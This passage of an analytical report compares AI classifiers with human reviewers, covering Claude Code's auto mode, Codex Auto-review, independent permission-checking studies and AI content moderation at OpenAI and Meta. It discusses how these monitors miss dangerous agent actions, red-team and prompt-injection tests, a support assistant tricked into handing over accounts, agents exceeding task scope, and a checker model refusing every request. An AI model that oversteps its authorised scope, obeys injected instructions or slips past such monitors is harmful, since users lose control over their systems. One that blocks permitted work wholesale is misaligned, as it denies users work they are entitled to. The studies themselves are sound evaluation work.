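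OpenAI, which sells the rival coding agent Codex, has drawn a more cautious conclusion from the same reasoning. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent prompts lead people to turn off all restrictions, write overly broad exceptions, or approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI's remedy is Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on requests to go outside Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same size whoever reviews the requests. The developer documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. *权限* ("Permissions"), an OpenAI help page in Chinese, recommends asking for approval in most tasks, and users have to enable Auto-review themselves.

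Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. They don't report what share of such cases people catch, so OpenAI's case for replacing manual approval includes step 1 of the argument from human error but lacks the comparison needed for step 2.

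### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic made that comparison. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same 1,053 commands.

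The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
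| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this study, keeping the user as a second check on the classifier would have added very little. If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, more than auto mode alone by the 6 in the table. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also helped least with the commands that auto mode missed, where their help would have been most useful. They blocked 5.2% of these (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937). If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed may have looked more innocent to the testers too.

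Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic presents this as evidence of fatigue, and it may well be, but the decline explains only part of the result, since testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to worry about a computer that wasn't theirs. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't address these other causes.

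The sample is large enough that chance can't account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear how far the gap would carry over to real work. A developer who approves the deletion of her own company's database will suffer for it, while a tester in a throwaway environment risks nothing except perhaps some standing with the vendor, which would make people look worse than they are. But the testers knew they were being watched, which often makes people more careful, and the dangerous commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real accidents tend to involve commands that look reasonable. I expect the same people would do better with their own projects at stake and worse with subtler commands, but nobody has measured either effect.

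The study also planted only dangerous commands, so it measured misses but not false alarms. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of three coding agents, shows how misleading a miss rate can be by itself. With a stronger model, Claude Code's checker had 1 miss out of 24 instead of 10. But the stronger model had refused to answer every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 actions that the user had authorized, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Auto mode's 89% is very unlikely to come with a false alarm rate that high, given the 0.4% that Anthropic measured in March, but that rate came from different actions and an earlier classifier model.

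### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic opens its case with a simpler number, which is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It infers that many of them are "clicking through reflexively". The inference needs a further fact, namely how many of the prompts were unsafe. If a share u of prompts is unsafe, and users have a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, then

approval rate = (1 − u)(1 − f) + u × m.

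The approval rate alone doesn't show how many prompts are unsafe, how often users approve the unsafe ones, or how often they reject the safe ones. If users see 100,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and reject 3,000, those rejections could include all 100 unsafe commands or none of them. The approval rate would be 97% either way. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of these prompts, so the users would be rejecting too many. Many of their rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, since people also reject commands when they want the agent to try something else.

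The same reasoning would count against the models. In a snapshot of internal use that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%, but that rate alone doesn't show that it had stopped checking them properly. The approval rate in Claude Code rose from 93% in the March post to 97% in August, which could mean that users had grown more careless or that newer models were proposing fewer bad commands.

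Block rates can be misread in the opposite way. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include at least one denial by the classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶). Gusto's figure could therefore come from false alarms alone, even if the classifier had no real dangers to catch.

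In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. This is a better clue to how people review, although it doesn't measure accuracy either, because users may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted. It suggests that users don't approve whatever appears on the screen. A plan comes once, in readable language, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the user with a line of code.

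This suggests a comparison that the study left out. Anthropic could have tested people who saw only the few riskiest commands, each with a plain explanation of what it would destroy, or people who approved a plan that set limits on everything after it. *Noise* recommends roughly this kind of redesign before giving up on human judgment. The 13.6% figure applies to people using a stream of prompts that Anthropic designed and could have redesigned. People might still have done worse than the classifier after a redesign, since even the fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

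### Careful reviewers and the March figures

In March, Anthropic had tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, which Anthropic calls "the honest number" in its post. With only 52 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

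Anthropic also wrote in the post that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who turns off all checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, a caveat that the August announcement doesn't repeat. It said auto mode was meant for people who skip the checks, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the trouble. By August it was comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts", and reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. Both assessments can be true because they compare auto mode with different kinds of users.

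The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases also favours the careful reviewer. Some were actions that an employee had denied, which means human review had worked, and others were actions that somebody flagged afterwards. The set can't be used to estimate how often people miss dangerous actions, since it would leave out the ones nobody noticed. But it does show that attentive users were stopping real mistakes, and that the classifier would have let some dangerous actions through.

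The larger study also doesn't rule out a careful minority. Each tester saw one planted command, so a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or that about a tenth of testers would catch 95% of dangerous commands and the rest would catch 5%. In the second case, auto mode would make the careful tenth less safe and everyone else much safer. Anthropic would have to show each tester several planted commands to distinguish the two cases. An average is a reasonable basis for choosing a default but a poor one for telling a particular user to stop reviewing, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

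### Real sessions and commissioned tests

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

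This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work with real consequences, which the tester study lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Then 63 manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 in auto mode. Auto mode has the lower rate per session only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode in those months, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

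Using a model as the grader is another problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the studies of panels of model judges found. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, the grader is least likely to count the harm that auto mode lets through. It would have helped to have people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were harsher than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. No people reviewed the same attacks, so the test measures how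 well the classifier performs but can't show whether it performs better than human reviewers.

The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. The classifier accounts for little of Claude's result, because even with every check turned off, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

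Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the core of Anthropic's argument. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is a better solution than constant approval prompts. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. The study also lacks a comparison with this approach, even though a good sandbox limits the damage whether the reviewer is a tired person or a classifier.

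### Independent tests

In April, an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had already tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the task were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the task allowed (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). That figure includes file edits that Claude Code allows without sending them to the classifier. Of the 160 actions that did go to the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

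Ji and colleagues attribute the large difference between these numbers and Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". They made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Most real requests are presumably less ambiguous, so 81%, like 11%, is not an estimate of auto mode's everyday miss rate.

In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Each product's checker judged the actions of its own agent, so the rows below are not a fair ranking.

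| | Forbidden actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its checker was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the same 24 forbidden actions more than once, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

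The reference labels explain much of the poor performance. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The labels allow it to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentions this limit, and the checker approved deleting a colleague's files. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so calling these errors of judgment is a little harsh. But the user might well have known whose files they were, and an approval prompt gives the user a chance to use that knowledge. Neither team tested real users, so it is unknown whether they would do so.

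Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When all three agents repeated the tasks from the start with the rules in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The rules came from the answer key, and a real user's would be less complete, but this is still the closest thing to a test of redesigned human oversight. People may contribute far more by stating the limits once, at the start, than by answering fifty prompts.

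A third group, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), found a modest benefit from auto mode. In *Shall We Approve?*, they report that 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. On a harder set of 102 tasks, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of matching harmless tasks. The group ran Anthropic's software with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results apply more to the design of auto mode than to the product customers use. They were also promoting their own approval system, which did better.

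None of the three groups included human reviewers. Their results are a good reason to doubt that 89% would hold on ambiguous tasks, but a tired user might do even worse on them. Anthropic's study is the only direct comparison among these tests.

### What Anthropic gains, and who checks the agent now

Anthropic benefits when people interrupt its agent less, and it says so fairly openly. Auto mode makes it practical to leave its models running for hours on large tasks, and these longer runs also increase paid use of the models. Among business customers that have adopted auto mode, developers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though this may partly be because developers who already rely heavily on agents have the most to gain from auto mode and are more likely to adopt it.

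However, Anthropic also acted against its own interest in some ways. It stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's share of their usage, although that also removes a reason to avoid auto mode. It published the classifier's 17% miss rate rather than only its 0.4% false alarm rate, and it told careful reviewers that auto mode might leave them worse off. A company interested only in promoting the feature would have left out the miss rate and the warning. Including them makes Anthropic's other figures more believable, but doesn't make up for the comparisons it didn't run.

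For the typical user who clicks through prompts, the evidence probably still favours the classifier despite the study's flaws. To catch as much as the classifier, people would have to be several times more attentive in their own projects than they were in the test environment. For users who review carefully, Anthropic has no evidence that auto mode is safer, and it advises in its documentation against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

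Some customers already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once. He goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands in their settings, so preventing those commands never depends on the classifier.

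In most sessions, the next person to look at the agent's work is whoever reviews the finished code. Anthropic now sells a product for that stage too, *Claude Ship*, in which Claude reviews pull requests, handles fixes and applies the team's approval policy. A team that used both products could have Claude write the code, approve the commands and review the result, while people set the policies and handled whatever Claude passed back to them.

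Such a team would have fewer chances to notice the classifier's mistakes, and the same might be true of Anthropic. Anthropic drew some of its 52 real cases from commands that its own employees had refused. According to Willison, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic have since said that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. Employees who are no longer asked to approve commands can't refuse them, so Anthropic will need another source of cases in which a person disagreed with the classifier.

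## Content moderation: OpenAI's and Meta's claims about human reviewers

Large platforms have long used software to remove spam and copies of known illegal material, and human moderators, many of them working for outside contractors, to judge posts that need interpretation. A language model can do some of that interpretation because it can apply a platform's written policy to a post it has never seen. OpenAI proposed this use in 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now does it on a huge scale. Both companies cited the failings of human moderators, but they gave less detail about their comparisons than Anthropic gave about its 1,053 testers.

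### OpenAI's 2023 offer

In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI proposed that platforms let GPT-4, then its best model, decide whether posts broke their rules. A platform's policy experts would write a rule and label a few examples. GPT-4 would use the rule to label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts would ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the rule, and rewrite it. After enough rounds, GPT-4 could apply the rule to the platform's posts, or the platform could use its labels to train a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

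OpenAI's case against human moderators was fairly mild. It argued that they label content inconsistently, because people interpret policies differently and some take longer than others to absorb a policy change. It also said the work puts them under mental strain. OpenAI stood to gain if platforms agreed, because a platform that wanted GPT-4 to enforce its own policy would have to pay to use it. *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes the classifiers OpenAI already gave developers for free, which covered only a few fixed kinds of content, such as hate and self-harm.

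OpenAI promised "more consistent labeling" from GPT-4, but its own test results were less impressive. McKay's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* reports that GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained moderators, and that experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 can improve online platforms’ content moderation efforts* (2023) said GPT-4 "can outperform" the lightly trained group, which overstates the result McKay describes. On this evidence, a platform unhappy with its lightly trained moderators could have got better decisions by training them more. GPT-4 may still have been the right choice because it was cheaper or faster, or because it spared people the work, but those reasons are separate from human error.

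The promise of consistency was also doubtful. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* objected that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Yagubyan later measured this variation in two small OpenAI models. OpenAI's procedure probably does make decisions more consistent, but partly by rewriting ambiguous rules, which would help human moderators too. A fair comparison would give the rewritten rules to both the model and the human moderators.

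Techdirt also quotes two specialists who were more impressed. Dave Willner, who had recently left his job as OpenAI's head of trust and safety, doubted that GPT-4 was more accurate than he was, but thought it "competitive for at least some categories" with the median working moderator. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory said GPT-4 had often outperformed other moderation software in his students' tests. Those tests compared only software, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was better than people.

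GPT-4 is several generations out of date, so its tie with lightly trained moderators is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. By 2025, Meta, TikTok, Roblox and X were all promoting greater reliance on AI moderation, according to The Star. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, said it used AI only where it had much higher precision and recall "than humans at scale". Meta has published more figures than the others.

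### Meta's change of direction

In January 2025 Meta said that its automated systems had made too many mistakes, and it restricted them to severe violations such as drugs and fraud. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, Meta would review lesser violations only after a user reported the post, and several human reviewers would have to agree before removing it. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had since fallen by more than 75%. Some of that drop probably came from removing fewer posts overall, because Meta had also abandoned several rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

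Fourteen months later, Meta was replacing human reviewers with automated systems and citing the reviewers' mistakes. This is compatible with its earlier position, because the systems it restricted in 2025 were mostly older classifiers, which struggle with satire and new slang, while the new ones are large language models. But both times, Meta publicized the errors of the kind of reviewer it was cutting back.

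Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first sign of the new argument. It mentioned a test in which language models beat both the existing software and human review at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy such systems across its apps over the next few years. It said that in early tests the systems had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. As a result, Meta would rely less on outside vendors. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors supply thousands of contract moderators, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one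 of them.

Of these results, the one on solicitation comes closest to comparing AI with people doing the same job. If both examined the same posts, the reviewers did badly, missing at least half of the violations, since the AI can't have caught more than all of them. But if the AI scanned everything and the reviewers saw only what users or older software had sent them, they may have judged those posts well and never seen the rest. The same doubt applies to the 5,000 scam attempts. Catching them is valuable either way, but it may only show the undisputed point that a machine can look at more posts than people can.

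In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) broadened the claim, applying it to staff in the headline and to nearly all decisions about posts and ads in the text. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarize the same report but limit the 90% to certain types of content. Automating 90% of the reviews may remove less than 90% of the work, because the cases left for people are presumably the slow ones. If each takes five times as long as an automated case would have taken a person,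 they make up 36% of the original hours.

Meta disputed that the aim was to save money. It told the Financial Times that in its tests since March, language models had on average made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. In November it gave the Guardian the same two numbers as the result of its "latest tests", in a statement that Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes at length in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. It is a little odd that the numbers hadn't changed in five months, because by June Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The new model may have done exactly as well as the old one, or Meta may have been repeating an earlier result.

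| Date | What Meta tested | Result compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Celebrity impersonation | Better, with no figure given |
| March 2026 | Adult sexual solicitation | Twice the violations caught, over 60% lower mistake rate |
| June and November 2026 | An average over unspecified areas | 10% more violations caught, 13% fewer mistakes |

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

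The averages suggest that Meta led with an unusually good result. They don't mean that its systems got worse after March, because the March figures cover only one kind of violation. If the average gives equal weight to ten policy areas, including solicitation with its March score, the 100% gain in solicitation would alone produce an average gain of 10%. The other nine areas would then average no gain in violations caught and about 8% fewer mistakes. Meta hasn't disclosed the number of areas or their weights, so the actual results in the other areas could be better or worse.

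Meta also has not disclosed which languages it tested, how well it had trained the reviewers, or how many errors either side made. The missing error counts matter most for the 10% figure. If reviewers catch 60 of every 100 violations, catching 10% more means catching 66, and the miss rate falls from 40% to 34%. If they catch 90, it means catching 99, and the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%. Meta could report either result as a 10% increase, although the first would be a modest improvement and the second would eliminate nearly all missed violations.

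The number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose human reviewers make 10,000 decisions and get 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. With 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the models' error rate is 8.7%. If Meta then makes 20% more decisions because each one costs so little, the models make 1,044 mistakes in 12,000 decisions. The total rises whenever the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. Users might still be better off, since some of the extra decisions would remove scams that nobody had looked at before, but more users would lose a post they were entitled to keep.

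Meta has partly disclosed its reference labels. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. If the experienced reviewers' decisions are the reference labels, a model can at most match them more often than ordinary reviewers do. That is close to OpenAI's 2023 result, in which experienced moderators also did best. The comparison doesn't show whether Meta could have brought its ordinary reviewers closer to that standard.

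Meta's own statistics are weak evidence that it could have improved moderation by training its human reviewers better. During 2025 it improved reviewers' training and changed their workflows. These reviewers' labels feed into its estimates of prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks the rules. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to these changes. If that is right, and the new labels are more accurate, the retrained reviewers were recognizing about 50% more violating content than before. That is a much larger gain than the 10% Meta now reports for AI, but it concerns one kind of content on one platform, and the people who label samples for statistics may not be the ones who handle ordinary reports.

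### What happened to removals

Meta's published enforcement data offers another way to check the claims, because fewer mistakes should show up in it. Meta first published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. That still left at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. By the end of June 2026, after language models had taken over about half of the human review requests, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

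So automation on this scale did not cause a collapse in precision, and on Instagram the share of wrong removals may have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. This is some of the best evidence in Meta's favour, but it is indirect, because the figures combine removals by language models, older software and people, and precision doesn't count the violations that Meta missed.

The evidence on misses is harder to interpret. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. But Meta said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The drop of 0.03 percentage points is about as large as the earlier change on Instagram that came from retraining reviewers, when the content itself hadn't changed. As with Anthropic's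 model grader, the AI that measures prevalence may also miss the same posts that the AI used for removal misses.

A machine's errors also tend to happen at the same time. A reviewer who misreads a rule affects only their own queue, while a software fault can affect every user at once. Meta disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. An average error rate measured over a period without such a bug wouldn't reflect this risk.

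### Complaints from employees and moderators

Meta employees contradicted the company's account in the Guardian on 25 November 2026. They said that AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. They also said that users had a harder time getting such mistakes fixed because layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some half their former size. One employee had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. In June, staff had told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of how the models performed, which Meta denied.

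These employees have reasons to oppose the change because colleagues have lost their jobs to it, but they can also see failures that outsiders can't. Some outside evidence is consistent with their account. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count doesn't show that the takedowns were wrong, and it may have grown partly because more people knew where to report them.

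Meta replied that claims of political enforcement were "baseless", that users could appeal, and that its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. The 13% figure is an average, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about languages. Suppose 90% of decisions concern posts in widely used languages, where the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and the other 10% concern posts in less common languages, where it rises from 10% to 15%. The overall error rate is then 8.7%, which is 13% lower, even though users of the less common languages face 50% more mistakes. But Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Where Meta had no reviewers who could read a language, even a mediocre model might be an improvement.

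Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators in 2025 for the article that The Star carried, and they described similar failures at several companies. All but one said the AI tools they had to use made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who moderates for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and she and her colleagues ignored them. Another moderator said AI could reliably detect skimpy underwear but made no exception for someone standing near water. Several worried most about adults grooming children, because groomers use harmless-looking phrases to move a child to a less strict platform and change the phrases when software starts to detect them. Anyone with suitable posts could test these claims on a current model, which may no longer make some of these mistakes.

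Michael Nkoko, who had moderated for a Meta contractor, said the AI took down posts for no good reason, and when users appealed, he had to handle the appeals while still meeting his daily quota. Reviewers who have to hurry because of the software's mistakes will probably make more mistakes themselves, so the software's errors can make human reviewers look worse. Meta hasn't said whether the reviewers in its tests worked under such conditions.

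Appeals matter more when a model makes the first decision, because an appeal may be the first time a person sees the post. Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against losing an account, and will decide what to report to the police. It also promises that users can appeal the removal of a post, but doesn't say that a person will always decide those appeals. EU law doesn't let large platforms settle such complaints by automation alone, so European users may have a stronger claim to a human decision than others.

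### Savings and Project OT

Meta may have two motives for hurrying. It says it wants better decisions. The Financial Times' sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and that Meta wanted the money to help pay for its investment in AI.

A Reuters investigation showed that Meta was looking for such savings across the company. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff devised a plan in January 2026 called Project OT, for "Organization Transformation". AI agents would take over much of the daily work, and small groups of employees would supervise them. Meta confirmed that the plan was partly meant to cut costs and that some scenarios shrank certain teams by 60%, but said it never intended a cut of that size across the company. On 20 May it cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. The night before, Zuckerberg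 had cancelled a second round planned for November.

Project OT was not specifically about moderation, so it isn't evidence that Meta automated moderation mainly to save money. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by the internet rights campaign group APC, does report that the May cuts reached platform safety teams. The investigation also found a gap between how much the AI agents produced and how useful it was. Code changes to Meta's internal systems rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. In July Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected.

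Meta's AI support assistant is a more direct warning. Meta launched it in the same March announcement as the new moderation systems, to help users with tasks such as resetting passwords. By June, hackers had tricked it into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The assistant does a different job from the moderation models, but scammers and groomers will look for weaknesses in those too. Any weakness they find after the test won't count towards the 13%.

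Meta's averages may still be accurate, but the savings give it a reason to automate on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept, and some of its employees say it has done so.

### Reviewing Meta's own products

Meta had begun automating another kind of oversight a year earlier. Before it launches or changes a feature, staff assess whether doing so could harm users, for example by exposing their data or helping falsehoods spread. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents it had obtained about a plan to automate these reviews. AI would handle up to 90% of the assessments and give instant decisions, according to Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools*. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan covered sensitive subjects, including risks to young people, violent content and AI safety. Meta said that people would still review novel or complex cases,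 and European operations would keep more manual review.

The version of the report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025) links the plan to Meta's wish to move faster against competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. Product teams had needed approval from human assessors before releasing an update, which slowed them down. As with false alarms in coding agents, the company notices the delays at once, while a missed risk may take months to surface.

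It is also much harder to tell whether the AI assesses risks as well as people did. Developers can check a moderation model against experienced reviewers on thousands of similar posts, but a risk assessment concerns a product that doesn't exist yet. If the assessor approves a harmful feature, the harm may be difficult to trace to that decision. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some streamlining was reasonable but that pushing it too far would "inevitably" lower the quality of the reviews. Meta's public case for the change is mostly about speed, though the company may have good internal evidence that Krieger was wrong.

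### A comparison of accuracy and cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison of professional reviewers with language models outside Meta. It tested reviewers and six models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos that the advertiser would find embarrassing. They had to judge whether each video belonged to a category that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; or content for children. The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages, and 823 of them belonged to one of these categories.

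Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the best score among the models. The error counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded precision and recall.

| | Reviewers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Risky videos missed (of 823) | 25 | 16 |
| Safe videos wrongly flagged (of 677) | 16 | 154 |
| F1 score | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Total cost | $974 | $56 |

The model missed slightly fewer risky videos than the reviewers did, but it wrongly flagged almost ten times as many safe ones. GPT-4o missed more risky videos, about 140, but wrongly flagged only 44 safe ones. The reviewers were clearly better overall, but they cost about 65 cents a video, compared with 4 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2 cents for a smaller version that scored as well as Flash.

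Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. With the numbers in the table, reviewers would see about 960 videos instead of 1,500, and the total cost would fall to roughly $680. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the model's, the combination would wrongly flag only about 4 safe videos but miss about 40 risky ones, since both the model and a reviewer must flag a video before it is acted on. The saving would be larger on an ordinary feed, where most videos are safe and the model would pass most of them without human review.

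The study is biased in the reviewers' favour because their own labels formed the answer key. A senior member of the team checked only a sample, so any mistake outside it counted as correct. In one mistake that the senior colleague caught, a reviewer had not recognized a clip of the fictional serial killer Dexter, which all six models had classified correctly. But all six models mislabelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and they generally did worse on videos that weren't in English, which fits what Meta's employees told the Guardian.

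All four authors worked for Zefr, a brand-safety company, so the study isn't strictly independent. Their conclusion that AI cuts costs but people remain more accurate suits an industry that typically sells a mix of AI and human review. However, they released the videos and labels, so others can check the models' scores.

The larger problem with applying the study now is that much stronger models have overtaken all six it tested, so the gap of 0.07 in F1 has probably narrowed and may have closed. A new test would need better labels as well as newer models. No comparable public test of trained moderators against the models of 2026 seems to exist. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) built a benchmark from ten existing human-labelled datasets. Such a benchmark can show where a model departs from human judgment, but not whether working moderators would have done better. Meta could settle much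 of the question by publishing the posts it used, or a sample safe to release, with both sets of decisions.

### Harm to moderators

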